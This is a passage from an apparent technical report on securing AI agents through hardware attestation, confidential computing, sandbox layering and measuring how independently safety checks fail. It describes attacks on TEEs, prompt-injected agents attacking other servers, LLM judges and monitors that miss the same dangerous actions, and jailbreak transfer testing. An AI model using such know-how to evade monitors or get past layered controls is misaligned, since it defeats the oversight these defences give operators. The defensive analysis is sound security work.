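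NVIDIA both vouches for its devices and publishes their known-good values. This is practical because NVIDIA builds the firmware, but it means a match shows only that the device runs what NVIDIA released. If an attacker slipped malicious code into NVIDIA's build, the known-good values would match that code.

The reference files also need protection, because their format, CoRIM, allows them to be signed or unsigned. An attacker who can edit an unsigned file can add the hash of malicious firmware, and the verifier will then accept that firmware. CoRIM was still an IETF draft in early 2026, so a company that writes its own verifier should expect the format to change.

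Every firmware update changes the baseline values expected from a healthy server. If a company updates its servers before adding the new values to its list, healthy servers will fail attestation and their agents may lose access to their keys. It is safer to add the new values first, update a few servers, update the rest and then remove the old values.

Companies can easily forget to remove old firmware from the verifier's list of accepted hashes. Suppose version 8 of a network card's firmware fixes a serious flaw in version 7, but version 7 stays on the list because a few servers still use it. An attacker with administrator access to an updated server can reinstall version 7, restart the server and exploit the flaw. The verifier still accepts the server's report because the firmware has the manufacturer's genuine signature and its hash is on the list.

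Security version numbers help with this. The manufacturer raises the number when it fixes a flaw, and the verifier rejects firmware whose number is below a minimum, even if that firmware is on the list. Caliptra's certificates include both the firmware's number and a number stored in fuses. The fuses are tiny links that a chip can set only once, so they can stop older firmware from starting. But the owner then can't return to the old version, even if the new one turns out to be unreliable.

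CHIPS Alliance (2026) describes a proposal by engineers at Microsoft and KonaSense for more detailed baselines. Firmware for a server's management controller usually comes as one large signed image, so changing any package changes the hash of the whole image. The proposal measures each package separately and combines the hashes in a Merkle tree. A verifier could then reject images that contain a flawed package.

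In a mixed fleet, the reports differ as well as the hashes, because AMD servers, Intel servers and NVIDIA cards each describe their state differently. Birkholz and colleagues let the verifier translate each vendor's evidence into a common result, such as "approved firmware, debugging locked", so the key service can apply one rule to every machine. But firmware that someone with physical access can easily replace may then get the same "approved" result as a chip designed to resist tampering. The policy can account for this difference by also recording how strong each machine's root of trust is. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *Securing the Agentic Future*, an industry group's response to American and British government consultations, calls for standard attestation reports across AMD, Intel, Arm and NVIDIA.

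Old machines may have no usable root of trust. A company could let them run agents that handle public data but withhold keys and production credentials. It also has to check that it owns a machine, because an attacker can buy the same server and run the same approved firmware. Engineers from Google and AMD have specified a way for owners to install their own identity certificates in devices, and expect it to become part of SPDM 1.5.

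### Releasing a key to the agent's host

Suppose the parser agent's memory is encrypted, and its server needs the data key before the agent can start. A strict process would work like this:

1. The measured harness creates a temporary key pair and asks the key service for the data key.
2. The key service gets a nonce from the verifier and passes it to the server.
3. The server's TPM signs the register, the nonce and a hash of the temporary public key. The server adds its log of measurements and the network card's SPDM report.
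4. The verifier checks the signatures and the nonce, recalculates the register from the log and compares each measurement with the baseline.
5. The verifier sends a signed result to the key service, which also checks that the company owns the server and that this agent may use the key.
6. The key service encrypts the data key with the temporary public key and sends it to the server.

Without the temporary key, a compromised server could forward the nonce to a healthy server and present that server's report as its own. The key prevents this because the report would contain the healthy server's public key, so the compromised server couldn't decrypt the reply.

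| Server | Signature and nonce | Server software | Network card | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Valid | All on the accepted list | Approved, debugging locked | Release the key |
| B | Valid | Kernel withdrawn after a security flaw | Approved, debugging locked | Refuse, then update and restart |
| C | Valid signature, old nonce | All on the accepted list | Approved, debugging locked | Refuse and investigate a possible replay |
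| D | Valid | All on the accepted list | Debugging unlocked | Refuse and inspect the card |

Server B might be healthy, since nobody has shown that an attacker used the flaw. Refusing it still makes sense, because the verifier can't distinguish it from a compromised server. If the verifier is down, the key service should refuse every request, so an outage can stop every agent that needs to start. Companies may be tempted to add an emergency bypass, which an attacker would then try to trigger.

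### What a good report leaves open

Server A now has the data key in memory, and the key service can't take it back. If an attacker exploits a kernel bug an hour later, the start-up measurements will not change. The server can still answer a new nonce with a valid signature and the same good values. Requiring attestation every five minutes would catch a restart into different software, but not this attack. Restarting the server would at least remove malware that exists only in memory.

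Attestation also can't show that approved software is free of flaws. An approved kernel may have a bug that nobody has reported, and an attacker who finds it can exploit it without changing any of the measured bytes.

The attestation report describes only what someone chose to measure. If the measurements stop at the kernel, an attacker can replace the harness without changing them. Even if they include the harness, they don't cover the prompt, the files the agent reads or the model's next tool call. Measurements also don't stop an administrator who controls the server from reading the key in its memory.

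Attestation covers only part of what a secure machine needs. CHIPS Alliance cites the three principles of NIST's firmware guidelines, SP 800-193: protection, detection and recovery. Measurements help with detection, but another component has to block unauthorised changes and restore good firmware. Early versions of Caliptra left updates and recovery to other parts of the machine, while the newer Caliptra subsystem supports them directly.

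### Attesting the agent itself

Some proposals extend the chain of measurements upwards. After the kernel measures the harness, the harness could measure the model file, the tool descriptions and the policy that limits the agent's actions:

```
kernel  measures  harness
harness measures  model file, tool descriptions, policy file
```

A service could then base its decision on what the agent can do. For example, the authorisation server might issue a token for opening drafts only if the hash of the agent's policy file matches that of the company's "draft only" policy and its tool list contains nothing unexpected. The Confidential Computing Consortium wants to tie an agent's identity to a measurement of its code, and to replace fixed API keys with short-lived credentials that a key broker releases only after attestation. The TRACE specification and the IETF draft profile for agents would provide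 formats for some of this evidence.

The hash of a policy proves that the harness loaded the file, but not that the harness enforces it. Some coding agents don't enforce their list of permitted tools, so the policy hash could be correct while the agent used a forbidden tool. The verifier therefore has to know which rules each version of the harness enforces, and someone has to test whether it does.

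Closed models and remote tools are another difficulty, because they run on other companies' servers. Those companies would have to attest the servers themselves.

Agents also change as they work. If the parser agent installs a new skill at noon, a report from the morning no longer describes the agent. The harness could measure the skill before loading it and extend the register, but the verifier would then need a reference value for every skill an agent might choose. Allowing only approved skills keeps that list manageable but makes the agent less flexible. Memory is harder to verify because it changes with every task, so there is no known-good hash to compare it with.

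Delegation adds more machines to verify. Suppose the parser agent asks another company's agent to review its fix, and that agent calls a testing service. A good report from the parser agent's server doesn't cover the other two servers. Each would have to attest separately, and the final recipient would need evidence that all three reports are current and belong to the same task. Forough and colleagues call this compound attestation and list it as an open problem. They reviewed systems that protect parts of an agent, including AttestMCP for tool connections and BlockA2A for communication between agents, but found no widely established framework that joins such parts into a complete system.

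## Can confidential computing protect an agent from the machine's operator?

The operator of a rented server can normally read an agent's memory through the hypervisor, even if the server passes attestation. Confidential computing aims to prevent this by running the software in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a region that the processor isolates from the host's operating system and the operator.

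### How the processor shuts out the hypervisor

Suppose the parser agent's harness runs on a cloud company's AMD server in a confidential VM, which is a virtual machine inside a TEE. When the harness stores a token, the processor encrypts it on the way to the memory chips with a key that the hypervisor never receives. AMD's technology, SEV-SNP, also keeps a table of which virtual machine owns each block of memory, and the processor enforces it so that the hypervisor can't overwrite the harness's memory. *Mior* (2026), a paper on attacking SEV-SNP, explains that the encryption keeps the contents secret and the table protects them from tampering.

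The hypervisor still allocates memory and processor time, so the operator can slow the agent down or switch it off. The hypervisor also handles network and disk traffic, which passes through memory it can read, so the confidential virtual machine has to encrypt anything private before sending it out.

### Comparing the platforms

Forough and colleagues compare six TEE platforms. With all of them, the customer has to trust the chip and its maker.

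| Platform | What it isolates | What else the customer has to trust | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Part of one program, called an enclave | The code in the enclave | Not covered |
| Intel TDX | A whole virtual machine | Everything in the virtual machine, and Intel's TDX firmware | Covered only with a confidential GPU |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A whole virtual machine | Everything in the virtual machine, and AMD's security firmware | Covered only with a confidential GPU |
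| Arm TrustZone | A "secure world" beside the normal operating system | The device maker's secure operating system | Not covered |
| Arm CCA | A virtual machine, called a realm | Everything in the realm, and a small firmware monitor | Research prototypes only |
| NVIDIA H100 confidential mode | A region of the GPU's memory and the work done there | The GPU's firmware, and the TEE on the main processor | Covered |

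SGX has the smallest trusted computing base, but its limited protected memory suits a signing routine better than a whole agent. With TDX or SEV-SNP, a company can move an existing server into a confidential virtual machine with few changes, but it must then trust that machine's entire operating system. These platforms do little by default to separate programs inside a virtual machine. If code generated by the agent runs in the same virtual machine as the harness, a bug in the guest kernel could expose the harness's token to that code.

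CCA is Arm's newer design for phones and servers. It removes a hypervisor of about 300,000 lines of code from the trusted computing base and relies on a monitor of about 27,000 lines (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026, *AgenTEE*). When the paper was written in April 2026, nobody yet sold a chip with CCA.

Large models need GPUs, so a TEE on the main processor alone would leave the weights and the conversation exposed once they reached the GPU. NVIDIA's confidential mode protects them there, but it depends on TDX or SEV-SNP to protect the software that controls the GPU.

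### Following a prompt to the GPU and back

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe the encrypted links in a server with Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. A prompt takes this route:

```
User's device               in the clear
      |  network            encrypted
Confidential VM             in the clear inside the VM
      |  shared buffer      encrypted again for the GPU
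GPU                         in the clear inside the protected region
      |  links to other GPUs    encrypted
GPU                         produces the reply
      |  shared buffer      encrypted
Confidential VM             in the clear inside the VM
      |  network            encrypted
User's device               in the clear
```

Inside the confidential VM, the serving software needs the unencrypted prompt to split it into tokens, and the GPU needs unencrypted data for its calculations.

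The route is private only if the user's encrypted connection ends inside the confidential VM. Many web services end it at a shared entry server, where the operator could read the prompt before passing it on. If the harness runs on a different machine from the model, the prompt is also unencrypted there, so that machine needs its own protection.

### What confidential inference costs

Published measurements of confidential computing's performance overhead range from about 1% to nearly 40%. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) tested two models on a rented Google Cloud server with confidential mode on and off. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison on AMD processors. Serving software forms batches as requests arrive, so most of these tests fixed the rate of requests instead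 of the batch size.

| Source | Hardware | Model and load | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | 4 B200 GPUs, TDX | MiniMax-M2.7 (229B), long replies, tuned software | About 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200 GPUs, TDX | Same | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 GPU, TDX | Qwen3-8B, unmodified serving software | 35% to 39% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 GPU, TDX | Mistral-7B, 10 requests per second | 15% lower throughput, 22% longer wait for the first token |
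| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 GPU, TDX | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests per second | 17% lower throughput, 28% longer wait |
| Bodea and colleagues | 1 H100 GPU, SEV-SNP | Llama 3.1 8B, 1 request per second | Under 3% lower throughput, 40% longer wait |

The 40% in the last row amounts to only 9 milliseconds.

Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, attribute most of the slowdown on a single GPU to communication. Sending the GPU one command takes 3.5 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode. They tested a simplified model that sends about 181 commands per step, with a batch size of 8. Compared with normal mode, a step in confidential mode took 2.4 times as long when the processor sent the commands one by one, but only 4% longer when it sent them as a single package. The GPU's own calculations were no slower.

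This also explains why *EnclaveX* (2026) found that overhead on an H200 GPU was high for small batches and short inputs, then fell as they grew and calculation took up more of the time. Encrypted traffic between GPUs doesn't shrink in the same way, so spreading a model over more GPUs than it needs increases the overhead.

Wang and colleagues did not profile their system, so it is unclear how much of the 15% to 17% overhead better software would remove. They suggest reserving 15% to 25% extra capacity at first. Qwen3-30B-A3B also reached its limit sooner in confidential mode, at about 32 simultaneous requests instead of 40. The researchers ran the tests with Secure Boot off, so the results measure speed on a server that was not fully secured.

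Computing directly on encrypted data would avoid having to trust the chip, because the server would never hold a readable prompt. But Forough and colleagues put the slowdown from such methods at 100 to 10,000 times, so a reply that normally takes one second would take between 100 seconds and almost three hours.

Some designs save time by keeping only the sensitive parts of a model in a TEE and disguising the data they send to an ordinary GPU. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes an attack on such systems when they reuse precomputed secret values for speed. The attack recovered one layer's secrets from a LLaMA-3 8B model in about six minutes.

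### What an agent keeps and sends outside

Single-call inference has one prompt and one reply, and both can stay encrypted outside the TEE. An agent also keeps memory between sessions, uses tools that belong to other companies, and sometimes consults other agents.

The parser agent might store notes on past repairs in a vector store, a database that finds text by meaning. Forough and colleagues say that no deployed confidential-computing framework protects these stores. Encrypting the notes would stop the operator from reading them, but the operator could still replace the whole store with last month's copy. The agent would still pass attestation while working from outdated notes. To detect this, the agent needs a trusted counter or a similar record that the operator can't roll back.

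A tool call leaves the TEE because the outside service has to read the request to act on it. Even when the contents are encrypted in transit, the operator can see which service the agent contacts, when, and how much data it sends. A burst of traffic to the code host at midnight could reveal that a company is urgently fixing a flaw.

Two agents in separate confidential VMs can't share protected memory under SEV-SNP, because it encrypts each VM with its own key. They have to encrypt and copy every message. CAEC, a research design for Arm CCA, lets approved realms (Arm's confidential VMs) share protected memory. Forough and colleagues report that CAEC used up to 209 times fewer processor cycles than encrypted sharing, and that sharing one model between two realms cut total memory use by 16.6% to 28.3%.

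### Omega and AgenTEE

Bodea and colleagues built Omega to protect a group of cloud agents together. Omega puts many agents in one confidential VM and connects it to a confidential GPU. To separate them, the design uses privilege levels that AMD's processors provide inside a virtual machine:

```
Level 0   trusted monitor: measures the software, sets memory permissions
Level 1   platform and orchestrator: policies, storage, network, GPU
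Level 2   agents and the model service, each in its own sandbox
```

An agent at level 2 has no network connection of its own. To call a tool or another agent, it asks the orchestrator, which checks the request against a policy that the agent can't change. For instance, if hostile text tells a shopping agent that guitars must always be bought in pairs, a policy that allows only one purchase would block the second. For a money transfer, the policy can require the user's approval. Omega also keeps an encrypted log of actions and policy decisions, with a counter to expose attempts to restore an old version.

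Attesting everything for every request would be slow. In the Omega team's tests, attestation took 8.3 seconds for the platform, 15.6 for the model and 1.6 for the agent. Omega measures these parts once and reuses the results, so each later request adds only about 0.2 seconds to attest its input and output.

On web tasks with Llama 3.1 8B, each turn was 5% to 20% faster than with a separate confidential VM for every agent. Turns were 7% slower on average than with ordinary VMs and 36% slower than with containers. A new agent started about 181 times faster than a confidential VM, which took around 18 seconds to start.

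Omega's prototype lacked the privilege levels that are meant to keep agents from accessing the policy checker. Bodea and colleagues measured its speed without them, and estimated from a separate test that adding them would slow a task by at most 0.03%. The results are therefore better evidence of Omega's speed than of how well it isolates agents from each other. The team also checked the attestation protocol with a theorem prover, but the proof assumes the hardware works.

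AgenTEE, by Abdollahi and colleagues, protects agents that run on a phone or another personal device. In their scenario, the user trusts the device, but the companies that supply the model and the agent don't want its operating system to copy their work. Each supplier's component runs in its own CCA realm. A realm starts from a public image, proves to its supplier what it is running and only then receives the weights or the private instructions. The realms exchange messages through CAEC's shared memory, which the operating system can't read.

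The AgenTEE paper tested a chatbot and a travel planner on a small development board with an experimental version of CCA. Queries took less than 5.15% longer in AgenTEE than in ordinary processes. But the board was slow and the models ran without a GPU, so a typical chatbot query with Llama-3.2-1B took 278 seconds unprotected and 290 seconds in AgenTEE. The small percentage is encouraging, but it may not hold on a fast phone where the model takes two seconds and any fixed delay would be a larger share of the total.

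### Attacks with access to the hardware

An operator has physical access to the server as well as control of the hypervisor, and several attacks exploit this. In 2025, researchers from Belgium and Britain presented Battering RAM, an attack that broke Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV with a device costing less than 50 euros. According to KU Leuven, the attack leaves no trace and requires only limited access to the server's motherboard, which maintenance staff or a government might have. Intel (2025) confirms that the attack can read and change SGX's protected memory.

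TEE.fail, disclosed that October, affects newer servers. The Hacker News (2025) reports that researchers with physical access and equipment costing under $1,000 extracted secret keys from TDX and SEV-SNP, in some cases including attestation keys from fully updated machines. An attacker with an attestation key can sign a false report, and the researchers showed how to use such a key to run AI work on NVIDIA GPUs without the promised protection. In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker with physical access can make confidential VMs on Intel and AMD servers continue with outdated data, and can also forge attestation reports on TDX.

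Neither Intel nor AMD promises to stop such physical attacks. Intel says they fall outside what its memory encryption covers, and it did not plan to list Battering RAM as a vulnerability. It does offer an optional integrity mode on newer processors that gives some additional protection. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel keeps the same position on the later attack. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix for TEE.fail because SEV-SNP's threat model excludes physical attacks. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, it responds the same way to a physical attack reported by members of the Battering RAM team.

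The vendors stated these limits in advance, but the phrase "protects your data from the cloud provider" is easy to misread. The protection applies to an administrator with software access, but not to a technician who can open the server. Customers worried about physical attacks still depend on the operator's locks, cameras and staff checks.

Physical attacks also make it more important to check who owns a machine, since an attacker could break one server at home and divert other people's data to it. Intel suggests that platform owners use certificates to show which machines they control. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden that tested seven ways of tying attestation to an encrypted connection. None stopped an attacker from redirecting a user's data to a compromised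 machine. The affected systems include Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp.

### Attacks through software and side channels

SEV-SNP is supposed to keep the hypervisor out of a confidential VM, so attacks that need only software are more damaging to its main purpose. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes two such attacks. With Mior, a malicious hypervisor can read and change a confidential VM's memory or forge a valid attestation report. With Skyfall, privileged software on the host can recover data that a confidential VM leaves in the processor's cache.

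AMD responds differently to software attacks. It gave SKYFALL an official vulnerability number. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists released and planned fixes for another flaw, which could let an administrator compromise the integrity of confidential VMs on some Zen 5 processors. Customers should require the fixed firmware before they send any secrets. They can't rely on a vulnerable machine's own report if the flaw allows the operator to forge it.

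Side channels leak information without direct access to the protected data. When serving software splits a prompt into tokens, it looks up pieces of text in a table, and the locations it reads depend on the prompt's words. An operator who can observe these reads may be able to reconstruct the prompt. *OTRO* (2026) cites an attack called TDXRay that reconstructed prompts on Intel TDX with over 90% similarity to the originals. *OTRO* also proposes a way to disguise the reads.

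Running the model can leak data in a similar way. Some serving systems save time by skipping parts of the model that a token doesn't need. *SparSEEty* (2026) used the resulting pattern of memory accesses to recover system prompts, user prompts and replies from models running in confidential VMs on the main processor. The paper leaves open whether systems with protected GPUs have the same weakness.

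Timing can also reveal information, so NVIDIA restricts precise timers in confidential mode. The operator can still measure how long each request takes and how often the agent calls its tools. Both Omega and AgenTEE exclude side-channel attacks on the processor from their threat models. A company could hide some patterns by padding messages and sending them at fixed intervals, but this would slow replies and add traffic.

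### Does any framework join these parts?

In May 2026, Forough and colleagues found no established framework for joining these parts, but they judged several of the hardware parts ready for targeted use. The evidence supports both conclusions. Confidential inference is well advanced, and *OTRO* reports that Microsoft, Meta and Google are deploying it at production scale. Protection for an agent's memory, tools and peers exists mainly in research prototypes.

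None of the seven systems that Forough and colleagues compared in detail fully protected against outdated data or side channels. Omega came closest to covering a whole agent, but they rated its memory protection as only partial. They also credited it with full execution integrity. That rating is generous, because the prototype ran without its trusted boot and privilege levels.

Forough and colleagues also cite a 2025 industry survey of more than 600 IT leaders, in which 18% said their organisations used confidential computing in production and another 57% said theirs were testing it. Those figures cover all kinds of software, so they are better evidence of interest in the hardware than of readiness to run agents on it.

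### When the TEE hides the agent from its host

A TEE hides an agent's memory from honest operators as well as dishonest ones. Suppose hostile text leads the parser agent to attack other companies' servers. The cloud company's investigators could inspect an ordinary virtual machine's memory to find out what the agent was doing, but in a confidential VM they would find only encrypted data. NVIDIA's confidential mode also switches off detailed GPU profiling, because a profiler could reveal protected data.

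This problem is worse than the one Anthropic had with Cowork, whose virtual machine hid the agent from a company's security software. That company still controlled the host and could have looked inside the virtual machine. With a TEE, someone has to build the monitoring into the protected software before the agent starts.

*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) proposes such a monitor for regulators who need to test an agent without seeing its weights. KNOX first turns the user's request into a list of expected tool calls, permitted system calls and applicable regulations. For example, if the user asks the agent to summarise product reviews and email the result, the list would include one tool call to fetch the reviews and another to send the email. The monitor runs inside the TEE, where it checks each action against the list before it happens and records its decision. Regulators can then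 use attestation to check that the record came from the approved monitor.

In tests on Intel TDX and an H100, producing this evidence added less than 1% overhead. But KNOX requires the sequence of tool calls in advance, which would be difficult for the parser agent. It also uses a language model to judge whether actions comply with regulations, so that part of the check can be wrong. And a monitor's reports aren't reliable if an attacker takes over the confidential VM's kernel.

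The operator should therefore keep some controls outside the TEE. A firewall on the host can restrict the agent to approved servers even if everything inside the confidential VM has failed, and the hypervisor can always shut the VM down. But because the traffic is encrypted, the firewall can't distinguish a harmless draft from a stolen key when the agent sends either one to an approved server.

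## How are the layers joined, and do they fail independently?

Suppose a company protects the parser agent at every layer, and at 11:50 the agent asks to open its draft pull request. Seven components help handle the request, and each checks some evidence itself and depends on the others for the rest.

| Step | What the component checks | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| 08:00: the verifier attests the server | The chip's signature and the start-up measurements | The approved software has no exploitable flaw |
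| 11:30: the identity server names the harness | Evidence of which machine it is, and the process's properties as the kernel reports them | The kernel reports them correctly |
| 11:50: the broker gets a task token | The harness's identity and the developer's permission | The server is as healthy as it was at 08:00 |
| The harness approves the call | The tool and its arguments, against its rules | The call serves the developer's task |
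| The egress proxy passes the request | Which container sent it, and where it is going | The harness approved it |
| The code host opens the draft | The token's signature, audience, scope and expiry, and its own rule against merging | The agent's server is healthy, and the draft contains nothing secret |
| The log records the action | That nobody has changed earlier entries | Each component reported what it really did |

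Start-up measurements don't reveal an attack on the running kernel, so after a successful attack the harness keeps its identity and the broker still supplies a token. Measurement and identity may not be connected at all. If SPIRE relies only on the cloud provider's signed document, the agent gets its identity whether or not anyone has measured the server's software.

The proxy leaves another gap. It can check that a known container is contacting a permitted site, but not whether the harness approved the call, so code written by the agent could send the same request directly. The harness could sign each request it approves, and the broker could add tokens only to those requests.

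Some proposals link evidence from different layers. *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (2026) binds each action's token to the measurement of the TEE that received it, so a compromised host process can't reuse the token. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) goes further, with a single credential that covers the agent's key, the attested hardware and a person's signed approval. It reports no existing product that combines all three.

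### How GitHub joins the steps

GitHub Agentic Workflows is a service that runs coding agents automatically. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, the agent works in a container with read-only access to the repository. One trusted container filters the agent's network traffic, another adds the token for the model service, and a third starts the tool servers.

When the agent wants to open a pull request, a tool saves the proposed change to a file. After the agent finishes, ordinary code checks the file and removes secrets, and a second model looks for malicious changes. A separate job with write permission opens the pull request only after these checks. The workflow's author can also limit the number of changes, for example to three pull requests per run, as GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains.

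The separation is a strong point of the design because a hijacked agent can influence the file's contents but never holds permission to write to the repository.

GitHub trusts the processor, the kernel and the software that runs the containers, and warns that the higher layers may fail if one of these does. By default, the second model also uses the same AI engine as the agent, so text that misleads the agent might mislead that model too.

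### Comparing the published designs

| Design | What it enforces | Where | Who operates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red Hat's six layers | Limits on containers, programs, network access and tool calls, plus workload identity | In a company's cluster of servers | The company's platform engineers |
| CrowdStrike's seven layers | Limits on network, files, commands, tool calls and spending | Network, virtual machine, kernel and harness | CrowdStrike, for its own security experiments |
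| NVIDIA's OpenShell | Limits on files, network and credentials | A supervisor in each sandbox, under a central gateway | A developer or a company's platform team |
| OpenAI's advice | Payment limits, repository rules, network limits | As close as possible to the effect each one limits | The company, or the agent platform if it runs the agent |

These sources describe designs, and none measures how often attacks get through. CrowdStrike's *Secure Agent Harness Execution* comes closest, reporting that none of the company's offensive agents has ever escaped its sandbox. But CrowdStrike doesn't say how many attempts that covers, and it notes that some layers may be inactive in a given experiment.

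An attacker may not have to defeat each layer separately. CrowdStrike calls its seven layers independent, but the container limits and the process sandbox both depend on the kernel inside the virtual machine, so a flaw in that kernel could defeat both at once. The attacker would still have to get past the network layer and the virtual machine itself. CrowdStrike also has one gate for shell commands and another for tool calls, and acknowledges that neither backs up the other.

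Red Hat designed each of its six layers on the assumption that an attacker has already broken the one above. One layer is a scanner that looks for weaknesses before attackers do, but it doesn't block anything while the agent runs. Two others were due to use OpenShell, so a flaw in OpenShell could affect both. When Red Hat published the design in May 2026, OpenShell was still a planned addition to its product, and the gateway for tool calls was a preview.

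NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* explains that the supervisor starts before the agent and launches it with reduced rights. The central gateway can change network rules and credentials while a sandbox is running, but file and process limits change only when someone recreates the sandbox. An attacker who took over the gateway could therefore quickly open network access for many agents, but loosening their file limits would take longer and be easier to notice.

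The companies also differ over which control should make the final decision. In NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack*, the harness guides the agent, while the runtime beneath it decides what the agent may do. OpenAI relies more on the system that the action affects. This helps if someone steals the parser agent's token and uses it from another computer, because the code host can still refuse to merge even though the request never passes through the agent's runtime. A company needs both controls, since the runtime is better placed to stop the agent from reading a password file, which doesn't involve the code host.

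CrowdStrike's standard policy blocks every pull request, so it would not suit the parser agent. That restriction makes sense for agents that practise hacking, but a company that copied the design for ordinary coding would have to add an exception with its own limits.

### The arithmetic of shared failure

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that an attack has to pass three layers, and each layer fails to stop one attack in ten. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is:

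```
0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or one in a thousand
```

Now add a shared cause, such as a stolen administrator password, that defeats all three layers 2% of the time:

```
0.02 + (0.98 × 0.001) = 0.02098, or about 2.1%
```

The shared cause makes total failure about 21 times as likely. It also changes which improvements are worth paying for.

| Set-up (illustrative) | Chance that every layer fails |
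|---|---|
| Three layers, no shared cause | 0.10% |
| Three layers, 2% shared cause | 2.10% |
| Four layers, all exposed to the same 2% cause | 2.01% |
| Three layers, shared cause reduced to 1% | 1.10% |

Adding a fourth layer hardly reduces the risk, while halving the chance of the shared cause nearly halves it. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give a more extreme example with ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures always coincide, all ten fail together 10% of the time, which is worse than a single technique that fails 1% of the time.

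Even one in a thousand is a poor record against an attacker who can keep trying. Over a thousand independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is:

```
1 - 0.999^1000 = 63%
```

A shared cause of failure usually stays present or absent in a given system, however many times an attacker tries. If 2% of a company's servers have the same unpatched kernel, an attacker who tries a thousand servers will find about 20 that are vulnerable, but repeating the attack on a patched server will fail every time.

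### What tends to fail together

| Shared cause | What it could defeat at once | How to separate the layers |
|---|---|---|
| One kernel | Container walls, file limits, and any harness, proxy or broker on the same system | Run the proxy and the broker on another machine |
| One administrator account | Sandbox rules, broker permissions, repository rules and logs | Give each to different people, and send logs where none of them can edit the record |
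| One cloud control plane | Virtual machines, firewalls, identities and keys | Restrict who can use it, and keep some controls with another provider |
| One supplier | Every product that takes the supplier's updates, or every check that uses its model | Delay updates on some layers, and use checks that work in different ways |

The control plane is the service customers use to create machines, change firewall rules and manage access. An attacker with the right login can attach a virtual machine's (VM's) disk to their own machine, or rewrite the firewall rule that confines the VM, without having to break out of the VM. GitHub's design also has a shared supplier, since GitHub provides both the agent's firewall and the code host.

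Buying from two suppliers protects against a bad update from one of them, but less against mistakes that both make. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a classic experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written programs for the same task failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by five coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages, and again found substantial shared failures.

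*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) provides the best measurement for agents. It tested checks that decide whether an agent's action can go ahead. One check was a set of 174 fixed rules that match patterns in the action's text, and the others were language models acting as judges. The test set included 560 dangerous actions that the checks should have stopped.

| Pair of checks | Each alone misses | Both should miss, if independent | Both actually miss |
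|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

```
equivalent layers = ln(share that all miss) ÷ ln(typical share that one misses)

two judges:  ln(0.0518) ÷ ln(0.1054) = 1.32
```

The typical share is the geometric mean of the individual rates. On the stricter of Yang's two scoring methods, two judges together were worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers, while the rules combined with one judge were worth 1.9 to 2.1. Pairs of judges from different companies did little better than pairs from the same company. For example, an OpenAI model paired with a DeepSeek model was worth only 1.26 layers.

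This supports combining a model with fixed rules, but it doesn't make the pair safe. The rules missed 52.9% of actions involving cloud services, which they did not cover well. Nobody in the test was trying to get around the checks, and an attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them. On a set of risky commands from another research team, every check missed most of the cases, and the rules and judges were only about halfway to independence. Yang notes that the main test detected no link between the rules and the judges, but that this does not prove they are independent.

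### How to test for independence

The easiest way for a company to test whether its layers fail independently is to list, for each layer, which kernel it runs on, who can change its settings, where its updates come from and which service holds its keys. Any name that appears under more than one layer is a shared cause of failure. The list takes an afternoon to make and can reveal problems that simulated attacks would not, such as one engineer being able to edit both the firewall and the log.

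After that, the company can attack the whole system. It needs to run the same attack against every layer, because separate pass rates don't show whether the layers miss the same cases. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) does this for defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules. It takes the prompts an attacker developed against one defence and tests them on all the others. The company could test an agent's harness, proxy and code host in the same way.

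Switching layers off also helps test whether the others work without them. If the company lets a test version of the parser agent ignore the harness's rules, the proxy and the code host should still contain it. Testers can then give the agent root access inside its container, or use a test administrator account to change the sandbox's settings, and see which controls still work. Without such tests, the inner layers may stop every attack before it reaches an outer layer, so nobody would notice if the outer layer had stopped working.

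To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one attack in a thousand gets through, a company needs to run about 3,000 varied attacks, all of which fail. Even then, the result applies only to attacks like the ones it tried.

Two problems in Yang's study could also mislead a company that tests its own system. One judge sent 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a person for review. Its miss rate is 1.4% if those count as stopped and 9.8% if they count as missed. The lower figure is valid only if a person actually reads the requests. The provider also sometimes supplied a different model from the one Yang requested. This happened in 50 of 112 batches for one judge, and in 36 of those the only sign was a field recording the model's name. A company should therefore log the model version on every call and repeat its tests when the version changes.

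### What another layer costs

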